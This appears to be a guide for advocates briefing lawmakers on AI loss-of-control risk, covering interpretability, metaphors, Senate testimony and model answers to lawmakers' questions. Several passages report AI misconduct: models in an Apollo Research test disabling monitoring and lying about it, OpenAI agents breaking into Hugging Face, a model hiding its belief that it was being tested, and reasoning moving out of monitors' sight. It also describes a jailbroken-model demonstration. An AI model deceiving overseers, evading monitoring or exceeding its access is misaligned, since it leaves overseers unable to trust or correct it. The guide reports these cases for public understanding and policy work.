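Campaigners often say that nobody understands these systems. García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessing that researchers understood "maybe" 3% of how they work. In November 2025, the introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the subject, still stated that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A lawmaker who repeats either line in December 2026 could face an opponent with evidence that researchers know more than that.

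*Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that turns the numbers that make up a model's internal activity into readable text. One AI model writes a description of the activity, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more the description must have captured. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

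Nick Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and studies *neurons*, the small units that make up a network. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Based on a preliminary audit of a newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the signals neurons send have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, so the company stands to gain if the optimistic view gains support.

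Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not nearly enough to predict what an agent will do. Similarly, a lawyer can understand every word in a contract and still be unable to predict how a court will apply it.

The companies' own teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update*, by Jack Lindsey (3 December 2026), describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Anthropic now monitors its models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

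Lindsey also reports that an easier way of checking models is getting worse, even as researchers get better at looking inside them. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

A briefer could accurately say, "Researchers can now read some of what happens inside these systems, but not enough to promise how one will behave." This acknowledges the progress, and the argument for loss of control doesn't require a stronger claim. It would be better to leave out the 3% figure, because it was a casual remark and nobody has said what it was 3% of.

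### Where the common comparisons mislead

A comparison can get an unfamiliar idea across in a few seconds, but the listener may take more from it than the speaker meant. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI and set out what each emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI a "product", for instance, makes product safety law look like the obvious remedy. Maas doesn't think any of these terms is strictly right or wrong, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*.

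Metaphors influence which policies people prefer, but only to a limited extent. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime described as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to policies modelled on public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

García Martínez recommends the phrase "AI is grown, not built", and Bourgon told senators that developers do something more like "growing" AI than building it. The phrase conveys that behaviour emerges from a process, but it also makes AI sound natural, as if nobody had chosen the data or the rewards. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI, and one person compared it to a toddler that will grow older. Someone with that picture in mind may take "grown" to mean that AI will mature if we are patient.

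Dog breeding may be a better comparison. A breeder selects for behaviour without designing the brain that produces it, and is still responsible if the dog bites. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years, while companies release new AI models every few months.

"Black box" has a different problem. According to Maas, it conveys that AI is hard to explain and hold to account, but it can also hide the human decisions behind a system and make the technology seem impossible to change. Russell used the term more carefully, explaining that anyone with access can look at a model's internals but can hardly make sense of them. Lawmakers may misunderstand the phrase in a briefing. If the briefer has just been talking about plane crashes, they may think of a flight recorder, which investigators use to find out what went wrong. They may also think the company is keeping secrets, as Idaho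 legislators suspected about court software. A law that forces a company to disclose what it knows wouldn't solve the problem Russell described, because the company can hardly make sense of the internals either.

The chess comparison likens AI to a much stronger opponent, who will probably beat you even though you can't predict their moves. Russell used it, though only in a footnote, to explain that the danger lies in AI's competence rather than consciousness. Bourgon used chess to argue that once AI can do a task at all, it soon does it better than people.

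The chess comparison also assumes the point in dispute, that an AI system's goals would conflict with ours, because chess players want opposite things from the first move. A briefer should first explain how an agent could acquire a goal its makers didn't want, and only then bring up chess. The comparison also leaves out advantages that people have over an AI system, such as control of its electricity supply.

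In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) compared people at AI companies today to managers with AI employees. He said that if the companies automate their research, people will be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and will depend on the AIs to explain what is happening. The comparison suits lawmakers well, since they run offices and know how little information reaches the person at the top. It could also help the parliamentarian who trusted boards to stop dangerous projects.

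But employees have wages, reputations and a fear of prison, and a company can't make a thousand copies of its best employee overnight. *Mind The Gap* (2026) warns that regulators borrow human terms such as "reasoning" and "deciding" because they have no other vocabulary readily available, and companies' marketing encourages the habit. Avoiding all such words would make a briefing tedious. It's enough to say once that "the agent decided" means the agent produced one command rather than another.

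Maas suggests asking what a metaphor brings out, what it hides and what kind of regulation it implies. A briefer can ask the lawmaker similar questions, such as "Where do you think the employee comparison breaks down?" The answer will show whether the lawmaker has taken the comparison too literally.

### How three witnesses explained it to the Senate

Russell, Bourgon and Kokotajlo all warned senators that people could lose control of AI. Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe, wrote a statement for one of the private forums that Chuck Schumer organised in 2023. Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, spoke to the subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. He also submitted written testimony, so his five-minute talk is not fully comparable with the other two documents. The step counts are approximate.

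| | Russell, July 2023 | Bourgon, November 2023 | Kokotajlo, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Long written testimony with 44 footnotes | Five-page written statement | Five-minute talk |
| Where it starts | The history of AI since 1956 | Three numbered claims | The race to automate AI research |
| Why people might lose control | Models may absorb goals that nobody can inspect | Developers don't understand what they grow | AIs sometimes pursue other goals, and people are getting worse at noticing |
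| Steps to loss of control | About six | About four | About four, none of them about training |
| Terms a newcomer might not know | "End-to-end training", "parameters" | "Humans in the loop", "model evaluations" | "Chain of thought", "compute", "METR" |

Russell gave the fullest account of where an unwanted goal could come from. A staffer writing a memo could learn a lot from it, but nobody could repeat it in a brief conversation. The line people were most likely to repeat was a joke that far more regulations cover sandwiches than AI.

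Some of the testimony is also out of date. Russell told senators that language models couldn't reliably add long numbers or deliberate at length before answering, but today's models do both. The explanation of training has lasted much better, so a briefer borrowing from old testimony should use that part and leave out the list of things AI can't do.

Bourgon's statement is the easiest of the three to summarise because its third paragraph is already a summary. It says that AI will soon surpass people at most mental tasks, that people will lose control of it if they understand it no better than they do now, and that the US can reduce the danger. The argument is weakest where it moves from not understanding AI to expecting disaster, since doctors used anaesthetics safely for decades without knowing exactly how they worked. Bourgon answered that humans have wiped out other species without hating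 them, because those species got in the way of human goals. That shows what conflicting goals can do, but a newcomer would still need to hear why an AI system's goals should conflict with ours, which Russell explained and Bourgon largely left out.

By the time Kokotajlo spoke, senators had a real event to discuss, the attack on Hugging Face by the "Swarm". He referred to it as something they already knew about. The chairman, Josh Hawley, had opened an investigation into it earlier that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. Hawley had also been the senior Republican on the subcommittee that received Russell's testimony in 2023. Andy Kim, the ranking member in 2026, was not yet in the Senate then.

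Kokotajlo saved several minutes by relying on the incident, but he never explained why agents would do things outside their assigned task. A senator could have left the talk repeating that companies will put "AIs in charge of making the AIs" without being able to tell a constituent why that was dangerous. The talk would have worked better for newcomers if he had spent 30 seconds at the start explaining AI training and said "their written reasoning" instead of "chain of thought".

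### Getting an explanation the lawmaker can repeat

Lawmakers who support a campaign have to explain why, García Martínez points out, and they can't just say, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." In Washington the explanation often has further to go. The briefer tells a staffer, the staffer tells the member, and the member tells a colleague or a local radio station. The caveats tend to disappear first, so the short version should have one built in:

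> "Companies train these systems instead of writing them, so they can't be sure what the systems have learned. They're giving the systems more freedom to act anyway, and experts disagree about how badly that could go."

A message can be easy to repeat and still be inaccurate. "AI will kill us all" is easier to remember than anything in the seven steps. Lawmakers may not realise they've missed something, so a briefer needs to hear what they would say.

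Psychologists call one reason for this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. When people rated themselves again, their scores fell. The drop was much smaller for things like the plots of films, so people are especially overconfident about their grasp of how things work, which is what a briefing on AI has to convey. A briefer who has said "neural network" a thousand times could easily have the same illusion. Writing out the training step from memory before the meeting is a good check.

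An explanation can't be counted on to change a lawmaker's politics as well. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried to explain how a policy worked became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions on it. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three attempts to repeat the experiments. People again became less sure of their understanding, but their positions didn't become more moderate.

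Doctors and nurses find such gaps with a routine called *teach-back*. They ask patients to explain the instructions in their own words, and if anything is wrong, they correct it and ask again. A randomised trial published in 2015 compared this with the usual instructions in 254 emergency patients who had difficulty with health information. The teach-back group better understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up appointments, but the two groups rated their own understanding about the same. Briefers therefore have good reason not to rely on a lawmaker who says that everything was clear.

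When Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits by diabetic patients for a 2003 study, few doctors checked whether patients had understood what they were told. Doctors checked patients' understanding of only 15 of 124 new ideas. Patients whose doctors checked had better control of their blood sugar, although those doctors may have been better in other ways too.

None of these studies involved lawmakers or AI. Lawmakers need to judge a disputed argument, whereas patients need to follow instructions. Doctors also have an authority over patients that a visiting advocate doesn't have over a senator, who may resent anything that feels like a test.

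The briefer can avoid this by presenting the question as a test of the explanation. MPs hold regular meetings with constituents, called surgeries, so the briefer can say to an MP, "I've explained this badly before. If someone asked you about it at a surgery on Saturday, what would you say?" A staffer has to report back anyway, so the briefer can ask, "What will you put in your note to the senator?" The best time to ask is after the steps on training, because someone who still thinks an engineer wrote the AI's behaviour will misunderstand the explanation of agents.

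Suppose the MP replies, "So it's learned to disobey." The briefer could say, "I made it sound more rebellious than it is. It did what the training had rewarded, which wasn't quite what the company wanted." The briefer can then move on and listen for whether the MP's next question still assumes a rebellion.

Sceptics can do this without pretending to agree. The briefer can ask a lawmaker who thinks the whole argument is wrong to state it and say which step fails. Someone who replies, "I accept that they can't read the numbers, but I don't see why a cleverer system would be harder to correct", has understood the explanation.

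## Answering basic questions directly

Lawmakers who have followed the explanation will want to test it, and the 30-minute plan leaves 15 minutes for their questions. At a speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 60-word answer takes 24 seconds. A briefer who keeps to that length could take ten questions and still hear what the lawmaker thinks of the answers, whereas three-minute answers would leave time for five questions at most.

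### The form of a good answer

The first sentence should answer the question. The briefer then gives one reason or example, says how sure they are, stops, and checks that the answer dealt with what the lawmaker wanted to know. Nobody has tested this form on lawmakers, but it's easy to see what goes wrong without it. Suppose a member of Congress asks, "Is the chatbot my office uses dangerous?" A nervous expert might reply:

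> "It depends what you mean by dangerous. Current LLMs go through RLHF, which only gives you shallow alignment, and the real issue is instrumental convergence in agentic systems. People have been writing about this for decades. What Congress should really be asking is why there's no licensing regime."

An expert could defend most of that, but the member still doesn't know whether to tell the office to stop using the chatbot. The second sentence is nearly all jargon, the third starts a history lecture, and the last replaces the member's question with one the briefer likes better. This would be more useful:

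> "Not in the way we've been describing. The everyday risks are that it gets a fact wrong, or that someone pastes in a constituent's private details and the company stores them. I'm confident about that. Were you asking about the chatbot, or where the technology is going?"

The question at the end offers a choice, so the lawmaker can't reply with just a polite nod. Checking is worthwhile because people can feel that someone has dodged a question even when the answer was on topic. According to Intagliata, David Clementson, who studies political communication, looked at US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012 and found that whenever one candidate accused another of dodging, the accused had at least mentioned the topic. Candidates have a motive to make the accusation, and mentioning a topic isn't the same as answering. Still, a briefer may think an answer was clear when nobody else in the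 room does.

### Experiments on dodged questions

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested how often listeners notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In four experiments with 1,139 people, they played recordings of a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. Some listeners first heard the moderator ask about health care, while others heard a question about illegal drugs or, in one experiment, the War on Terror. Afterwards, everyone tried to pick the moderator's question from a list of four, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

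| Question before the health care answer | What the listeners were doing | Share who remembered the question |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Just watching | 88% |
| Illegal drugs | Just watching | 39% |
| Illegal drugs | Judging whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Illegal drugs | Checking whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Illegal drugs | Watching with the question on screen (separate experiment) | 88% |
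| War on Terror | Just listening (separate experiment) | 70% |

Listeners rated the speaker about as highly when he smoothly dodged the drugs question by talking about health care as when he answered a question about health care. This result is awkward for anyone who recommends direct answers. In another experiment, the speaker answered the question he was asked, but with many pauses and "um"s. Listeners rated him 2.78 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.24 for the fluent dodge.

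Clementson's experiments are more encouraging. Fradera's *Politicians* (2017) describes how Clementson showed 200 students and 200 older Americans videos of a reporter questioning an actor they took for a real politician. Both groups trusted the politician less when he changed the subject or refused to comment. But Clementson has also found that voters often miss dodges, according to Wake Up To Politics. Much of the difference may come from how obvious the switch is. Rogers and Norton's speaker also lost favour when he answered a question about terrorism by talking about health care.

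All these people watched strangers on a recording. Rogers and Norton leave open whether someone in a face-to-face conversation would notice more, because they care about the answer, or less, because talking takes up their attention.

A briefing also differs from a debate because a staffer may be taking notes. A staffer who writes down the member's question and then tries to write the answer underneath is in much the same position as the viewers who had the question on screen. The staffer also has a reason to look for gaps, since they may have to write a memo. Rogers told Pacific Standard's *Great Debate* that people are "fantastic" at spotting dodges when that is their goal. If the member asks about off switches and gets a reply about China, the reply may charm the member, but the staffer may later notice that it didn't address the question. Even if nobody notices, the member leaves without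 an answer.

The penalty for stumbling is a good reason to rehearse. *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, by Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues, draws on interviews with 22 members of Congress and 20 staffers. It suggests practising on a friend from outside the field and preparing answers to likely questions. Lawmakers have raised versions of the following ten questions in briefings, hearings and debates, and all of them are reasonable.

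### "Can't we just switch it off?"

> "Yes, we can usually switch off today's AI systems. A company can stop a model that runs on its own computers. It's harder if the system does its damage before anyone notices, or if there's a copy on somebody else's computers. Experts disagree about whether a future system could prevent us from switching it off."

According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the kill switch bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. Officials could order the company to shut the model down. The order would come too late if nobody noticed the problem, and it couldn't recall a model that a developer had already published for anyone to download.

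A sceptic can fairly reply that the most capable models need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so there are few places where a runaway copy could operate undetected. This is a strong argument about today's largest systems, but it would be weaker against an agent that could break into other people's data centres or rent computers with stolen money.

Someone who asks this question is probably assuming that a person will be watching, will recognise the danger and will have the authority to act. The briefer can ask, "Who would make that call, and how would they know?" Lawmakers can do something about both who has the authority and how that person would learn of the danger.

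### "Does it have to be conscious, or evil?"

> "No. It only has to keep working towards a result nobody intended, like a satnav that keeps sending you down a closed road. Whether AI could ever be conscious is a separate question, and experts disagree about it."

Most people get their picture of a machine that turns on its makers from films, and lawmakers refer to films too. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, opened a House hearing on competition with China by playing a clip from *The Matrix*, as thezvi recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. A lawmaker with that picture in mind may reason that a machine without feelings can't want to harm anyone, and stop worrying.

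García Martínez answers that a system can scheme simply by working out that the strategy its developer intended isn't the best one for its own long-term goals. This answer doesn't require the system to be conscious, but it does assume the system has long-term goals, which some experts also doubt. Yann LeCun argues that intelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves, since they didn't evolve as animals did. Other researchers reply that a machine wouldn't need such a desire to protect itself, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. Researchers can't be sure from the behaviour of today's agents what much more capable ones would do.

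### "Who programmed it to deceive people?"

> "In some tests, models have misled people because it helped them reach a goal, even though nobody wrote an instruction to deceive. Researchers designed those tests to find out whether this could happen, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use."

García Martínez uses the example of a December 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers gave models a goal, often telling them to pursue it at all costs, and let them discover that their developers planned to replace or restrict them. Some models then tried to disable monitoring or lied about what they had done. The obvious objection is that a model told to pursue its goal at all costs was arguably following instructions. The researchers also saw this behavior without such strong wording, but only rarely.

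The models in that paper are now two years old, and a lawmaker will want something newer. The OpenAI agent's escape is recent and well known, but the alarming part is the break-in, so a briefer shouldn't cite it as proof of deception.

"Who programmed it?" may also be a question about blame. Lawmakers are used to finding the person responsible, and "nobody programmed it" can sound like an excuse for the company. The briefer can add that a company chose to train and release the model, and that lawmakers can decide when that company should be liable.

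### "Won't the company's board stop it?"

> "It might. Boards can stop a project, and companies sometimes hold a model back. But directors depend on what managers tell them, and they know a rival may carry on if they stop. I wouldn't want the board to be the only safeguard."

Anthropic's decision to limit who could use Mythos is a good example of a company holding back. In the best-known case of an AI company's board taking on its own chief executive, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The episode shows how hard it can be for directors to win such a fight, but it doesn't show that they would ignore a danger, because they had complained that he wasn't consistently candid with them and hadn't cited a dangerous model.

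A lawmaker with business experience may point out that directors know the company far better than a regulator would and can face lawsuits if it causes harm. Both points are true, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and directors' main legal duties are to the company, while a serious accident could hurt people with no connection to it. If the lawmaker still trusts boards, the briefer and the lawmaker can discuss which test results a company should have to show its directors.

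### "Aren't company leaders exaggerating to attract investment?"

> "Some of them may be, since a warning can make a product sound powerful. But people with nothing to sell have also raised concerns. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak freely, and the head of MI5 has warned about future AI evading human control. Other independent experts think the danger is overblown."

García Martínez points to the academics who signed the 2023 statement and to employees who gave up money to speak out. Jacob Coxon is the latest such employee. According to the House of Lords Library, MI5, the UK's domestic security service, warned of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems, so a briefer shouldn't present the warning as a report of something that has already happened.

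A stronger form of the suspicion is that company leaders might welcome rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has criticised warnings from people who have put billions of dollars into the same companies. A briefer can agree that the motive exists, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

Briefers should also avoid presenting overlapping sources as independent. García Martínez suggests citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report and a speech by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, who said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Yoshua Bengio led the report, Kyle's speech relied on it, and Bengio also signed the 2023 extinction statement. A lawmaker who hears about all three may think three separate authorities reached the same conclusion.

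The best-known talking point about the statement also needs correcting. García Martínez's suggested wording begins, "In 2023, Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs", but Hinton and Demis Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes in October 2024, Hinton in physics and Hassabis in chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Hinton as an emeritus professor and Hassabis as a chief executive. Hassabis is also one of the company leaders whose motives the lawmaker is questioning. An accurate version would be, "Two of the people who signed in 2023 have since won Nobel Prizes for their work on AI."

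Small errors like this spread. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith telling the Lords in a debate on 8 January 2026 that hundreds of AI experts had "recently" signed the statement, which was then more than two and a half years old. Coxon's career is also easy to get wrong. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) mentions three years of research, which were split between OpenAI and Anthropic, with only the last four months at Anthropic.

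### "Won't China build it anyway?"

> "It might, and our laws can't stop it. But a system nobody can control would be dangerous for Beijing too, so there is something to negotiate about. The hard part is checking that everyone keeps to a deal, and experts disagree about whether that's possible."

Des Browne (2026), a former UK defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. His argument is strongest if every government is convinced that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster and a nine-in-ten chance of dominating its rivals might race anyway, especially if it expected the others to.

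There is a small precedent for agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But they set up no inspections, and training a model in a data centre is much harder to see from outside than a nuclear test. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that a peer who called for an international moratorium in January 2026 wanted "verifiable commitments" from all the major AI-developing nations, but someone would still have to work out how to verify them.

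A lawmaker who asks about China may mean that rules would let China take the lead, that treaties with China are worthless, or that a country the size of Britain can't make any difference. Each concern needs a different answer, so after a short reply it's worth asking which one the lawmaker means. Someone worried about losing the lead might accept rules that take American companies little time to follow, such as a requirement to report serious incidents, which would be useful whatever China does.

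### "What about the benefits?"

> "The benefits are real, and I don't want to lose them. AI that predicts the shapes of proteins is already helping researchers, and it doesn't have to be better than us at everything to do that. But some benefits come from the most general systems, and slowing those systems down would delay those benefits."

ControlAI's campaign text, which García Martínez quotes, separates "specialised AIs" for science and medicine from superintelligent systems. The protein work for which Hassabis shared the chemistry prize fits this distinction well. But general-purpose models now do serious research too, and a law would have to define the line between general-purpose and superintelligent systems. If a pause delayed a cure by two years, some patients who might have lived would die. An advocate who wants a pause should acknowledge this before the lawmaker raises it.

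The person asking may think they have to pick a side. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on AI, the session opened with the question of whether to feel "apocalyptic apprehension" or give its benefits an "unbridled welcome". Many of the people who worry most about AI also expect the largest benefits from it. Stuart Russell told senators in 2023 that human-level AI could be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars, and in the same testimony he warned about losing control of it. An MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety similarly told colleagues that both the potential benefits and the risks were real, according to Westminster Brief.

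A lawmaker may have something local in mind, such as a hospital trying out AI to read scans. The briefer can easily ask what it is, then say whether the proposal would affect it.

### "We failed with social media, so why try?"

> "It's easier to set rules for a technology before everyone depends on it. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so there's much less to check than there was with social media. Starting early improves the odds, but the rules could still fail."

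One parliamentarian asked García Martínez how anyone could manage something as powerful as AI when they hadn't managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez agrees with such doubts, and argues that now is the time to act because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. According to Parallel Parliament, the peer who wanted a moratorium drew the same lesson from social media in the January debate.

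The reply assumes that the trouble with social media was timing, but lawmakers may remember it differently. ABC News points out that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled in Congress, and that little has come of a Senate working group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards. If the real problem was lobbying or a lack of enforcement staff, an early AI law could fail for the same reason. "Nobody can uninvent it" also applies to AI already, because companies have released very capable models.

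This lawmaker probably accepts that AI could be dangerous but doubts that politics can deal with it, so more evidence about AI won't help much. The briefer could mention a partial success, such as the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which gave a regulator the power to fine platforms. The briefer could then ask what went wrong with the bills the lawmaker worked on, since the lawmaker will know more about that than the briefer does.

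### "How soon?"

> "Nobody knows. Some people building AI think it could outperform us at nearly everything within a few years. Other experts expect that to take decades, or doubt it will ever happen. I'd prepare for the early dates without assuming they're right."

At a Senate hearing in July 2023, the chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said the witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio, one of the witnesses, politely corrected him, saying it could be a few years but could also be a couple of decades. Anyone who kept repeating Blumenthal's version would have had to explain by the summer of 2025 why superhuman AI hadn't arrived. A lawmaker who has heard several such predictions fail has good reason to be wary of the next one, even though a missed date isn't evidence that the danger has gone away.

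*Superintelligent AI* (Westminster Brief, 2026) records a January 2026 reply to a Lords question, which said that both the definition of superintelligence and whether it is achievable are matters of debate. How soon AI will become dangerous also depends on which danger the lawmaker has in mind. AI agents already broke into another company's computers last July. In the 2023 hearing, Dario Amodei expected AI to give dangerous help with biological weapons within two or three years and thought truly autonomous systems would take longer.

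Lawmakers are often really asking whether the issue can wait until after the next election. The briefer can answer by comparing the early forecasts with how long it takes to pass a law. The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and peers were still proposing amendments the following August.

### "What do you want me to do?"

> "Please put this written question to the technology secretary. We've brought a draft. The answer won't solve the problem, but you should learn from it what powers the government already has."

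The reply should name one action and be honest about what it can achieve. Alex Sobel, for example, has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that ControlAI drafted. Backbench MPs' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. An advocate can still ask an MP to back the bill to draw attention to the issue, but shouldn't suggest that it is about to pass.

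In Washington, a staffer may ask which proposals the visitor supports. By September, the proposals included the kill switch bill, independent security audits, pre-release testing by the National Security Agency, and the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence. "All of them" is a poor answer because a ban and audits imply quite different views of how dangerous the technology is.

When a lawmaker asks "What do you want me to do?", one clear request works whether they are persuaded or are signalling that time is up. If the request is small, as with the kill switch amendment, the lawmaker may ask why it is so small when the danger is so great. The advocate should then say what they would ultimately like.

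### Finding the belief behind an objection

Some lawmakers say "That won't happen" instead of asking a question. García Martínez advises briefers to follow up, and Suhay and colleagues likewise recommend asking questions to find out where the disagreement lies. "What do you think would stop it?" is a good question because lawmakers usually answer by naming the safeguard they are relying on.

| The lawmaker's reply | What they may believe | What to discuss next |
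|---|---|---|
| "Someone would pull the plug." | People will notice in time | How operators detect a problem, and who can act |
| "No company would take that risk." | The company would bear the cost itself | Who pays if outsiders are hurt |
| "The government wouldn't allow it." | Ministers already have the powers and the information | Which powers exist, and what companies must report |
| "It's only a computer." | Software can't do much in the real world | What an agent can do with email, money and other people's computers |
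| "It can't even get my train times right." | AI isn't capable enough to be dangerous | How a system can be poor at one task and very good at another |

The briefer is guessing at what the lawmaker believes, so they should say the belief back and let the lawmaker correct it, for example by asking, "So you'd expect the security services to spot it first?" If the lawmaker agrees, the two can discuss what the security services can see. The lawmaker may be right, and may know about a safeguard the briefer has never heard of.

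A briefer should answer a lawmaker's direct question before asking one in return. Replying to "Can't we switch it off?" with "Who do you think would do that?" is another way of dodging the question.

### Saying "I don't know"

Sooner or later a lawmaker will ask something the briefer can't answer, such as whether a company's insurance would cover damage done by an AI agent. APS, the American physicists' society, advises its members to say that they don't know off the top of their head but will get back to the office, and then to do it. A fuller version might be:

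> "I don't know. I'd guess it depends on the policy, but I'm not a lawyer, so please don't rely on that. I'll ask a lawyer and email Priya by Thursday."

Briefers don't have to offer a guess, and doing so is safe only if they clearly label it as one. García Martínez suggests telling lawmakers to take an answer "with a pinch of salt" when the subject is outside the speaker's expertise. Suhay and colleagues go further and advise scientists who aren't policy experts not to advocate particular policies as experts, though they remain free to do so as citizens. An AI researcher could say, "I can explain how these systems fail, but my view on who should regulate them is only my opinion as a citizen."

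Briefers should distinguish between what they don't know and what nobody knows. They can promise to follow up on the insurance question, because a lawyer could look up the answer. If they promise to find out when superintelligence will arrive, they will end up sending a guess, because nobody knows. If they know something but can't share it, they should say so instead of pretending not to know.

The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) tells committee witnesses that they can ask for time to consider an answer or seek advice, and can offer to reply in writing if they don't have the information to hand. They can also send a note to correct the transcript. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House. A private briefing has no such rule and no transcript, so the briefer has to keep a list of what they promised to send.

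The email should repeat the question, so that a staffer who wasn't in the room can see whether the reply answers it:

> "You asked whether ministers could order a UK data centre to shut down a dangerous AI system. In some cases they could, according to the minister, Kanishka Narayan. He told MPs on 16 June that the government could order a regulated organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it if national security was at risk. I haven't been able to find out how quickly that would work. I've asked a lawyer who follows the Bill and will write again by the 20th."

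If the 20th comes and the lawyer hasn't replied, the briefer should write anyway and say so.

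## Presenting evidence and saying how certain it is

A staffer can use Hansard to check what a minister told the Commons. Most evidence about AI risk is harder to check, and each kind supports a different sort of conclusion.

| Evidence | What it can support | What the lawmaker also needs to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Live demonstration | A system can do something | How many attempts it took, and whether a web search would do as well |
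| Laboratory test | A behaviour can occur under certain conditions | Who designed the conditions, and how closely they resemble ordinary use |
| Real incident | Something went wrong outside a researcher's scenario | Who investigated, and what they couldn't examine |
| Expert statement | Informed people hold a view | Who disagrees, and what the speaker stands to gain |
| Poll | How people answered one question at one time | The exact wording, and who paid for the poll |
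| Press article | A reporter found something out | Whether the original documents agree |

### The House demonstration of April 2026

On 22 April 2026, researchers invited all House members to a closed-door session to see AI models without their usual safeguards. The researchers came from a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, according to *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* (Battafarano). *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) reported that members could question the models themselves. In the researchers' own comparison, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while an altered one gave instructions.

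The session showed that altered models will answer questions that ordinary ones refuse. It was much weaker evidence that the answers would work. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but few members could have told a correct answer from one that was confidently wrong. Nickel's account mentions no comparison with a web search, which members would need to judge how much danger the models add. The session was also about people misusing models, so a briefer shouldn't cite it as evidence of loss of control.

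The word "jailbroken" may have misled some of those present. It usually refers to tricking a model, which the company running it can try to prevent, but someone had switched off the ability to refuse in some of the models in the room. If someone does that to a model on their own computer, the company that made it can't undo it. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called for guardrails afterwards, but a law requiring them on ChatGPT wouldn't affect a model that somebody had already altered.

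Most of the public evidence of what the session changed is what members told reporters on the way out. Committee members said it had given them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A week later, the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, and the chair of the House's China committee announced an investigation into Chinese AI models (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). The demonstration may not have prompted the investigation. The day after it, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff classified briefings that touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models, and the investigation's announcement raised the same complaint.

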